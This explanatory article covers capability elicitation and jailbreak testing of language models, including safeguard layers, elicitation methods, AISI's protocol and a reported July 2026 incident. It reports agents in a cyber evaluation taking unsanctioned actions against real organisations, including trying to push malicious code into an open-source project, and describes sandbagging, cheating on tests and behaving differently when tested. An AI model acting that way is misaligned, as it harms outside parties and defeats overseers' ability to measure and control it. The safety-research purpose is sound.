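# Capability elicitation and jailbreak research: finding out what AI models can and cannot do

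## Capability, default behaviour and safeguards

Capability elicitation and jailbreak research are two branches of AI safety testing. Elicitation means bringing a model's performance on a task close to the best it can reach, through better instructions, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a deployed model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers do both kinds of work, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They concentrate on fields where expert help could do great harm, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. This testing is necessary because a model's behaviour in ordinary use is a poor guide to what a determined person could get it to do.

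### From pretraining to product

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Being able to do some chemistry makes a chemistry textbook easier to predict, so the model learns chemistry even though nobody sets out to teach it. It picks up law, Latin, programming and many other subjects in the same way. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow an exam question with the answer or with more exam questions.

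Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewards the answers that people or automatic checks rate more highly (reinforcement learning). The conversational manner and most refusals come from this stage. It is less clear how much ability post-training adds. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed that model's exam results mainly to pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The gap was larger on some individual exams. On a US chemistry olympiad paper, the base model scored 51.7% and the post-trained model 63.3%, but that is a difference of seven questions out of sixty and could be luck.

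Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure how much of an ability is already in a model. They take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

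$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program that adapts a model to a task may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters. If a short program is enough, the model must already hold most of the information needed. In tests on school mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes brought open models to strong performance on some of the tasks. Pretrained checkpoints could reach that performance too, but typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to achieve their best results. Pretraining therefore made the performance possible, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it, at least on these three tasks and in the two small models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, that were compared across training stages.

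Other results complicate this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint expanded what the model could solve, while the same method after supervised fine-tuning only sharpened what it could already do. *Represented but misread* (2026) links the decline of one ability to post-training, and attributes the loss more to how models read information out than to how they represent the text.

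The product a customer uses contains more than the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of protection, collectively called safeguards, for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and outputs during a conversation and block those they classify as harmful. Afterwards, the company analyses usage for patterns of misuse. Anthropic also limits access. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and the company released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic concedes that no single layer is a perfect defence and relies on the combination.

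The layers also catch harmless requests, partly by design. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and sets them to flag some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. The biology safeguards were less selective at first. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers it instead, so a biology exam given to Fable 5 in June would have mostly tested another model. An August update cut these substitutions by about 85% in the company's own testing.

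### Capability and propensity

In safety testing, a capability is what a model can do under some feasible way of prompting, equipping or training it, regardless of what it does by default. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a philosophical version of this definition, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. They identify the model with the core function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one, and they count everything else, including content filters, as background conditions. On this view, a filter changes what an observer sees but does not change the model's capabilities. Refusal training alters the parameters, so strictly speaking it produces another model.

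*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a more statistical definition, on which a capability is present if the model's average score, over a range of questions and a range of prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. That suits a researcher who wants to know how a model usually performs. For safety the average over prompts is the wrong quantity, because an attacker will use the best prompt available and ignore the others. The safety notion is closer to a maximum:

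$$\mathrm{Cap}(M) = \max_{e \in E} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\,[\,m(M_e; q)\,]$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $m$ is the score, and $M_e$ is the model after elicitation method $e$. The method might be a prompt, a scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts) or a round of fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between this maximum and the score an evaluator measured. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, recommends elicitation because without it evaluators may seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve.

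A capability claim depends on $E$, the set of feasible methods, which varies with the resources of whoever is using the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering brings it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it, whereas an evaluator worried about well-equipped attackers would count an ability as present if a few days of fine-tuning could supply it.

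A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given setting. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, bring out the contrast with a model from educational testing. There the probability of success rises with ability $\theta$ and falls with difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets its steepness. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band with limits $b_l$ and $b_u$:

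$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

One of the propensities they measured is a model's willingness to answer when it is unsure. A model that is too willing gives unfounded answers, while one that is not willing enough declines questions it could have answered. In their experiments on six families of models, propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone. A wrong or missing answer can therefore result from a model's propensities even when its ability is adequate.

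### Four reasons for a failed answer

Suppose a model gets this question from a hard chemistry exam wrong: how much silver chloride dissolves in a litre of 1.0-molar ammonia solution, if the solubility product is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the formation constant of the silver–ammonia complex is 1.6 × 10⁷? Silver chloride hardly dissolves in water, but ammonia binds the silver ions, so more of the salt dissolves. Each ion binds two ammonia molecules. The answer is 0.048 moles, but a student who forgets to subtract the bound ammonia from the total gets 0.054.

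One failure does not establish that the model cannot do problems of this kind. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers could all produce it. So the evaluator writes fifty variants with different salts and concentrations, supplies worked examples and a calculator, and lets the model make many attempts. If the score still stays very low, inability becomes a plausible explanation.

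A model can also score low because the evaluator tested it badly. The prompt may have allowed only a number as the answer, with no room for working, or the grading script may have accepted "0.048" but marked "4.8 × 10⁻²" wrong. Evaluators can check for this by keeping the model fixed and changing how they test it. If the score jumps when the model may write out its steps, the ability was there. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to distinguish between easily fixable faults like these, limits that some adversaries might overcome in particular contexts, and fundamental constraints.

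A refusal is usually easier to recognise because it appears in the transcript. A model with heavy caution training may decline because the question mentions laboratory reagents, or a broad classifier may block the question. But if the product switches to a weaker model, the result can be an ordinary wrong answer, and an automatic grader that checks only the final number could miss the switch. The evaluator should read transcripts, record which model produced each answer, and repeat the questions with the classifiers off on a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum recommends very similar models, which it calls "low-refusal models", because standard safety training masks capabilities that even attackers with few resources could reach. If the helpful-only version returns 0.048, the earlier failure did not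 come from a lack of ability in chemistry. However, this version has different parameters from the product, so its results carry over only as far as the two models are otherwise alike.

The last possibility is sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a test. The model could give the correct answer, 0.048, but gives 0.054 instead, and the transcript looks like an honest mistake. Evaluators can look for inconsistency, such as a model that solves the problem in a tutoring session but fails it when told that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. They can also fine-tune the model briefly on correct answers and check whether it improves more than so little training could explain.

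No test in this list detects inability directly. An evaluator infers inability by ruling out the other explanations, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on how well the evaluator has ruled them out.

### Testing the model and testing the product

Elicitation and jailbreak testing are easy to confuse because both involve getting a model to do something it did not do at first. Elicitation is meant to find out what the model can do, so the evaluator removes any obstacles, including refusals and classifiers. A jailbreak test examines those safeguards, so the tester leaves them on and works from outside the deployed system to learn what a user can get out of it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model is able to do X" from "a user is able to do X using the model". They point out that inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model cannot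 create malware itself. The reverse also happens, when a model has an ability that no user manages to access.

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different conditions. An evaluator who tests capability on a product with its safeguards on will mistake refusals for ignorance. Safeguards also can't be tested properly on a model that has no dangerous knowledge, because the evaluator will credit them for the model's ignorance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* therefore recommends evaluating both the whole system and the underlying model.

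Neither test measures harm. That requires measuring the capability gain, or uplift, which is what a user can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the usual design, a controlled trial in which one group works with the model and another works with, for example, only web search.

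### What the combinations mean for risk

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can argue in two ways that a model poses acceptable risk. The developer can show that the model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that its capability and planned safeguards are similar to those of a model that safeguards have made safe. Capability and safeguards are separate facts about a deployment, and they combine in four ways.

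| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability present** | Risk depends on the safeguards continuing to hold. A new jailbreak, or theft of the model's parameters, would expose the capability. | Highest risk. Users can reach the capability by asking, or with a jailbreak that is already in circulation. |
| **Dangerous capability absent** | Low risk. The safeguards mostly inconvenience legitimate users, but offer some cover if the evaluators missed something. | Low risk for as long as the capability really is missing. A jailbreak may succeed and still yield little of use. |

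Real cases are matters of degree, and "present" means above a threshold that the developer or a regulator has chosen. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong in the same row because they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is protected mainly by classifiers, and Mythos 5 mainly by restricted access.

The lower right-hand cell is the least stable. It includes models that anyone can download, strip of their refusals and train further. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* warns that such models might become much more dangerous as post-training and scaffolding methods improve, so a model can move up a row without any action by its developer. This is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

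Developers mostly have to place their models in this table based on what testers failed to do. If testers could not elicit a capability, the model is assumed to lack it and goes in the bottom row. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulation, lists adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations and argues that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. One method that reliably succeeds is enough to show that a capability exists, but even a hundred failed methods do not rule out that another would work. Vergara-Browne and colleagues face the same difficulty when they measure a task's complexity mathematically. The true minimum program length is uncomputable, so each program they find gives only an upper bound on the task's complexity, and failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

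Failing to jailbreak a model does not prove that it is safe. The result depends on the attackers' skill and the hours they put in as well as on the defence, and people who attack the product after its release may have more skill and more time. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, but in the same passage it said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

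## Elicitation methods and how much each adds

The weight a failed test deserves depends on what the evaluators tried. Methods range from rewriting a question to retraining the model, and they differ in cost and in the access they need. Anyone with an account can write a better prompt, but switching off a classifier requires the developer's cooperation. Retraining requires either a copy of the model's parameters or access to a fine-tuning service from the developer.

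Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to compare these methods in 2023, in a survey of what they called post-training enhancements. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar range, five to twenty times, in its guidance on elicitation. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the models it covered could not work for hours on one task, and on recent systems the gain varies so much between tasks that a single multiplier is of little use.

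### Prompts and worked examples

Prompting changes the text that the model continues, but not the model's parameters. An evaluator can state the task more precisely, specify the format of the answer, ask for written working before the conclusion (chain-of-thought prompting), or include a few solved problems before the real one. Written working helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a page of working gets hundreds of times more computation than a one-word answer. It also records intermediate results that the model can use. Solved examples show what sort of answer the evaluator wants.

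Changing a prompt requires only ordinary access to the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, suggests revising prompts by hand or having another language model optimise them. The gain from wording alone is hard to measure for 2025 and 2026 models, because evaluators tend to change the prompt, the tools and the budget together. Developers now train reasoning models to write out their reasoning without being asked, so asking for it probably adds less than it once did.

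Adjusting the prompt still prevents spurious failures, since a model's result on a prompt that suits it badly is poor evidence of what it could do. The Frontier Model Forum advises asking the same question in several forms, so that the score reflects knowledge rather than one phrasing. But tuning the prompt to each model makes models harder to compare. The International Network recommends always keeping the scoring rules fixed, and standardising prompts and settings only as far as the purpose of the test requires.

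### Tools and scaffolds

On its own, a language model only produces text. A scaffold is software that turns that text into actions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Typical tools are a command line, a Python interpreter and a web browser. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so a scaffold for long tasks must handle the overflow. It can drop the oldest material or replace it with a summary written by the model, which developers call compaction. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, treated written reasoning, a command line and some way of managing long tasks as the minimum for an evaluation. Any customer who can program can build a scaffold with these features.

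The scaffold can greatly change a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently the model solves each level compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results, published on the same day: 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

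Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation grows long.

OpenAI had already found that these features matter, as it reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played with the official harness, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in a higher score,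 but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra, on games outside the public set, also suggest that these features help.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

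The two headline figures come from different effort settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points. So the elicitation gap varies even for one model on one benchmark, depending on how good the first attempt was. The best Standard run scored lower but cost more, at about $26,000 compared with about $19,000 for the best Adapter run.

Astra's score of 62.7% is the right one to compare with other companies' models, because it comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of TNW's own, instead compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. About 37 points of that difference came from the change of harness, though Astra's improvement over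 Sol on the Standard harness is still very large.

The right estimate of what a user can get out of Astra is 99.9%. OpenAI recommends retained reasoning and compaction to its API customers and uses both in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so both clearly count as feasible methods. A safety evaluator who ran only the Standard harness on a comparable test of dangerous skills would have badly underestimated the model, even with correct scoring.

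ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and execute code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and plan, and for some games it produced small software libraries. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. This difference makes PRO-LONG unsuitable for comparing Astra with people. Someone estimating misuse would include the tools, since an attacker would have them too.

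The size of this gap is not a reliable guide to the gap on other tests. ARC-AGI-3 rewards remembering what happened many moves ago, which the Standard harness makes difficult. A chemistry exam with self-contained questions would probably show a much smaller gap.

### More computation per answer

Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it requires no special access, only more money or time. In Astra's Standard runs, going from "none" to "max" raised the score by 27.5 points, but "low" scored below "none". Evaluators therefore have to try several settings, since a higher one doesn't always help.

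For agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, the corresponding setting is a cap on the total number of tokens they may use. Evaluators set these caps to keep tests affordable. For a long time the caps made little difference, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for cyber abilities, each reran part of their private test suites with much larger budgets. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

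Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If $B$ is the number of tokens allowed per attempt, then over the range AISI tested

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b \log_2 B$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the tasks. Every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, $b$, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. The sums were still modest. At the 50-million-token limit an average run cost about $10 and the dearest less than $60. The expense comes from having many tasks and repeating each of them.

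AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other fields. Raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, improved by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Its earlier report cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software tasks.

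A tight token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. In cybersecurity and software engineering, tasks that take a skilled person longer also take an agent more tokens, so the longest tasks are the first to exceed the cap. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who set the cap at 10 million would have seen every attempt fail.

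AISI also expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The estimated trend across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Both results are somewhat uncertain. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably involves extrapolation. Two of the strongest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had by then solved nearly all of the longest tasks even under the 2.5-million cap, so the suite can show little of what a larger budget adds for them.

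If the success rate is still rising with budget when the evaluator stops, the score is a lower bound. AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for the point where a larger budget stops producing more successes on harder tasks. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for any run to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

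### Repeated sampling

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Anyone who can pay for the extra queries can simply ask again. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails all of $k$ tries with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

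If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, ten tries give it about an 18% chance of at least one success, and 100 tries give it about an 87% chance ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$). If its true success rate is zero, no number of tries will help.

Evaluators call this measure pass@k. The formula applies to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average score into it can go badly wrong. An average of 2% might mean a 2% chance on every task, or it might mean that the model always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others. A hundred tries would lift the average to 87% in one case and leave it at 2% in the other. It is safer to record $n$ tries on each task, count the $c$ successes, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ tries would include at least one of them:

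$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A batch of 100 answers with about two correct ones is useful only to someone who can identify them, because picking one at random succeeds only 2% of the time. A programmer can run tests, and someone in a hacking exercise can see whether they got into the target system. In these fields, the 87% chance of getting at least one correct answer is a realistic estimate of success. A person following an unfamiliar laboratory procedure may need weeks to discover that it was wrong, and each failure uses up time and materials.

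An imperfect check helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a user's check always accepts a correct answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, the fraction that are correct is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.29$$

so about seven in ten accepted answers are still wrong. Taking the most common answer (self-consistency) needs no checker, but it fails when the model tends to repeat one mistake. In the silver chloride problem, if 30 of the 100 answers forget the bound ammonia and only two are right, the vote goes to 0.054.

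Evaluators should give a model as many tries as a malicious user could make. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends counting one success in many attempts as a success where the threat allows for it, as in coding. For other cases, it mentions weaker methods, such as self-consistency or choosing the best of several answers.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind AISI's wider results, describes runs in which a model could submit up to 999 answers and revise its approach between submissions. This setup suits a hacking task, where an attacker would know at once that an attempt had worked. On exam questions it is more generous than ordinary use, because an ordinary user has nobody to confirm which answer is right. This may account for part of the 22% gain on academic questions.

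### Removing refusals

A helpful-only model answers questions that the released version refuses, so the possible gain depends on how often the released version refuses. If the released version refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its measured score is $(1-r)a$. With 60% refusals and 70% accuracy, the score is 28%. If the refused questions are no harder than the rest, the helpful-only version would score about 70%. On a test with no sensitive content, the two versions should score about the same.

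For a closed model, only the developer can supply such a version. Developers sometimes remove only some safeguards for trusted testers. For example, they switch off their cyber classifiers for AISI's tests, which removes the external filter but leaves any refusal training in the model. Outsiders can train the refusals out of models that anyone can download. Evaluators with none of these options may use jailbreaks, which can lower the quality of the answers. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, which jailbreaks they tried and what effect these had.

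### Further training

Supervised fine-tuning for elicitation trains a model on solved examples of the kind of task in the test. METR recommended at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and acting as an agent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators may learn little from benchmark scores taken before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a model's full capability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* warns that a model might do best with strategies that no human would use, so training it to imitate human solutions would hold it back. The evaluator may also have too few training examples.

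Reinforcement learning needs no human solutions, because it rewards whichever of the model's own attempts an automatic checker accepts. It builds on repeated sampling: at a 2% success rate, 100 attempts yield about two that the training can reinforce. If the success rate is zero, the training has nothing to reinforce, and the evaluator has to start with easier problems or give credit for partial progress. Like repeated sampling, reinforcement learning depends on a reliable checker, but only during training. If it raises the success rate on a single try from 2% to 60%, even users who can't check the answers benefit. It is usually the most expensive method on the list, since the evaluator pays for both the attempts and the training.

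Both kinds of training need access to the parameters or to a fine-tuning service, and neither shows whether the model already had the ability or acquired it during training. Before-and-after scores are scarce for the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026, as they are for helpful-only versions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got strong results from very small additions to a model, but they worked with small open models. The well-measured gains come mostly from methods that outsiders can apply, such as better scaffolds and larger budgets. This may only reflect who publishes, so these methods do not necessarily add the most.

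### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Evaluators have so many settings to adjust that they can easily mislead themselves. The AI Security Institute has drawn up a checklist that treats elicitation as an experiment. Researchers first establish a baseline, which is the same model's score on the same tasks before they change anything. They then choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. Before drawing conclusions, they look for and fix major failures, such as a tool that does not work. They also try to test every prompting technique that might help.

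Comparing a result with the baseline shows whether a change of method made a difference, but when several changes are made at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's increase from 13.3% to 38.3%, for example, is the joint effect of retained reasoning and compaction. Separating their effects would require runs with only one of the two switched on.

AISI also warns against data leakage, which happens when information from the final test influences the choice of method. Suppose that a model's true success rate is 30% and the evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be about 42%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's success rate by 12 points, and the same prompt would score about 30% on new questions. In practice the overestimate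 would be smaller, because the prompts share the same questions and their scores would be correlated.

The remedy is to hold back some tasks until the end. The International Network calls the failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Drawing on AISI's protocol, it recommends three separate sets:

- two to five tasks for exploring by hand how the model behaves;
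- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts, settings and tools;
- the remaining 20–30% for a single final evaluation, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning.

The percentages are a rule of thumb. With a very large collection of tasks, a much smaller share is enough for tuning.

Reporting is the last part of the protocol. AISI's researchers write up both negative and positive results in a common format so that colleagues do not repeat failures. The International Network also wants a record of each setting tried, why the evaluator kept or dropped it, the model version, the number of attempts and the company that served the model. The company matters because different providers can run the same model with shorter context windows or less precise arithmetic, which can lower its scores. A quick check is whether scores on the exploratory tasks roughly match the developer's published results.

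Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Typical examples of cheating in AI tests include looking up the answers online and using solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to learn how a model succeeded as well as why it failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model could solve after further engineering.

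AISI also uses elicitation to imitate attackers with different skills and resources. To imitate a capable attacker, it has given models open internet access and had some of their filters removed. One of these tests went wrong in the summer of 2026.

### The July 2026 testing incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of seven models, with 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI allowed live internet access so that the models could download tools, and it had the developers' misuse classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

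Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

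No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. AISI itself had opened the internet connection. It had not told the agents what they could use the connection for, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that no solution existed within the permitted scope. These problems can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because agents also did so in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

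Similar incidents happened in tests that were not meant to allow internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that a configuration error at Irregular had let OpenAI's models reach the internet during a test, and that a model had exploited a real website. Anthropic identified four incidents in cyber evaluations that one partner had built. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection.

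AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes, which its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports as complete. Evaluators must now justify internet access case by case, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. Monitoring runs during the test and can flag or block an action as it happens. Evaluators also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and they check beforehand that the intended solution works. AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test must stop.

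Tighter controls may make evaluations less accurate. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model limited to a few approved sites may score lower than it would in that attacker's hands. AISI hopes that fine-grained controls will keep most of the realism. Another option is simulation. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time without exposing any outsiders. How well such results carry over to the real world depends partly on whether a model behaves differently when it treats its surroundings as a test. AISI could not settle that even for the July runs, where its analysis of whether the agents treated the situation as real gave mixed results.

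## Revealing a capability versus teaching one

Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of problems, an evaluator fine-tunes it on worked solutions, and it then solves 60%. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the model a new one. If the model already had the ability, an easier method, such as a prompt nobody has tried yet, might also bring it out. If the ability came from the training data, only someone with similar data can repeat the result, and they could probably get it with other models too.

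*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capabilities by what prompting can elicit. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating French words into English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. This definition is narrower than the one safety evaluators need because it excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning can reach.

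Sometimes a plain request is enough to reveal a capability. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) found that none of 300 stories and pieces of advice from three commercial models solved a problem through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. When asked directly for such solutions, the same models supplied them in 80–87% of trials. One person did all the labelling, but the result is not surprising.

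When only training works, an evaluator can look at four kinds of evidence:

- **The number of examples.** A handful of examples probably holds too little to teach a whole skill.
- **What the examples contain.** If the answers are not in the training material, the model must have got them from somewhere else.
- **Gains on other tasks.** If training on algebra also restores geometry, the algebra problems probably did not teach the geometry.
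- **A control model.** The evaluator gives the same training to a model that lacks the ability and compares the improvement.

### Three hard cases

A model with a chemistry textbook in its prompt needs no training examples, so counting examples would class the ability as already present. Checking the book's contents gives the opposite answer if the book includes the solved problem, and an unclear one if it only explains the method. A chapter on silver complexes may not contain the figure 0.048, but it does include the step of subtracting the bound ammonia. Gains on other problems don't settle the matter, because a good chapter helps with every problem of that type. A more useful test is to give the book to a control model with no background in chemistry. If it does just as well, the chemistry came from the book and the original model only had to read it.

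In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that depends on searchable text probably offers an attacker little, because the attacker could read the text directly.

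If a model succeeds only after a million training examples, the training could easily have taught it the skill, and some of the examples probably resemble the test questions closely. But the number alone doesn't prove that the training taught anything, because a developer may have suppressed an existing ability so thoroughly that restoring it takes a long time. A control model again helps. If it improves at the same rate, the original model had no head start, but if it needs three million examples to reach the same score, the original began with part of the skill. Many real models may be best described as having part of the skill before training.

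Reinforcement learning can teach a model new capabilities even though it gives the model scores instead of solutions. A program that learns chess by playing against itself receives only the rules and the results, but it could not play well before training. An evaluator who looks only at what the training material contained would wrongly conclude that the model already had every capability it gained this way.

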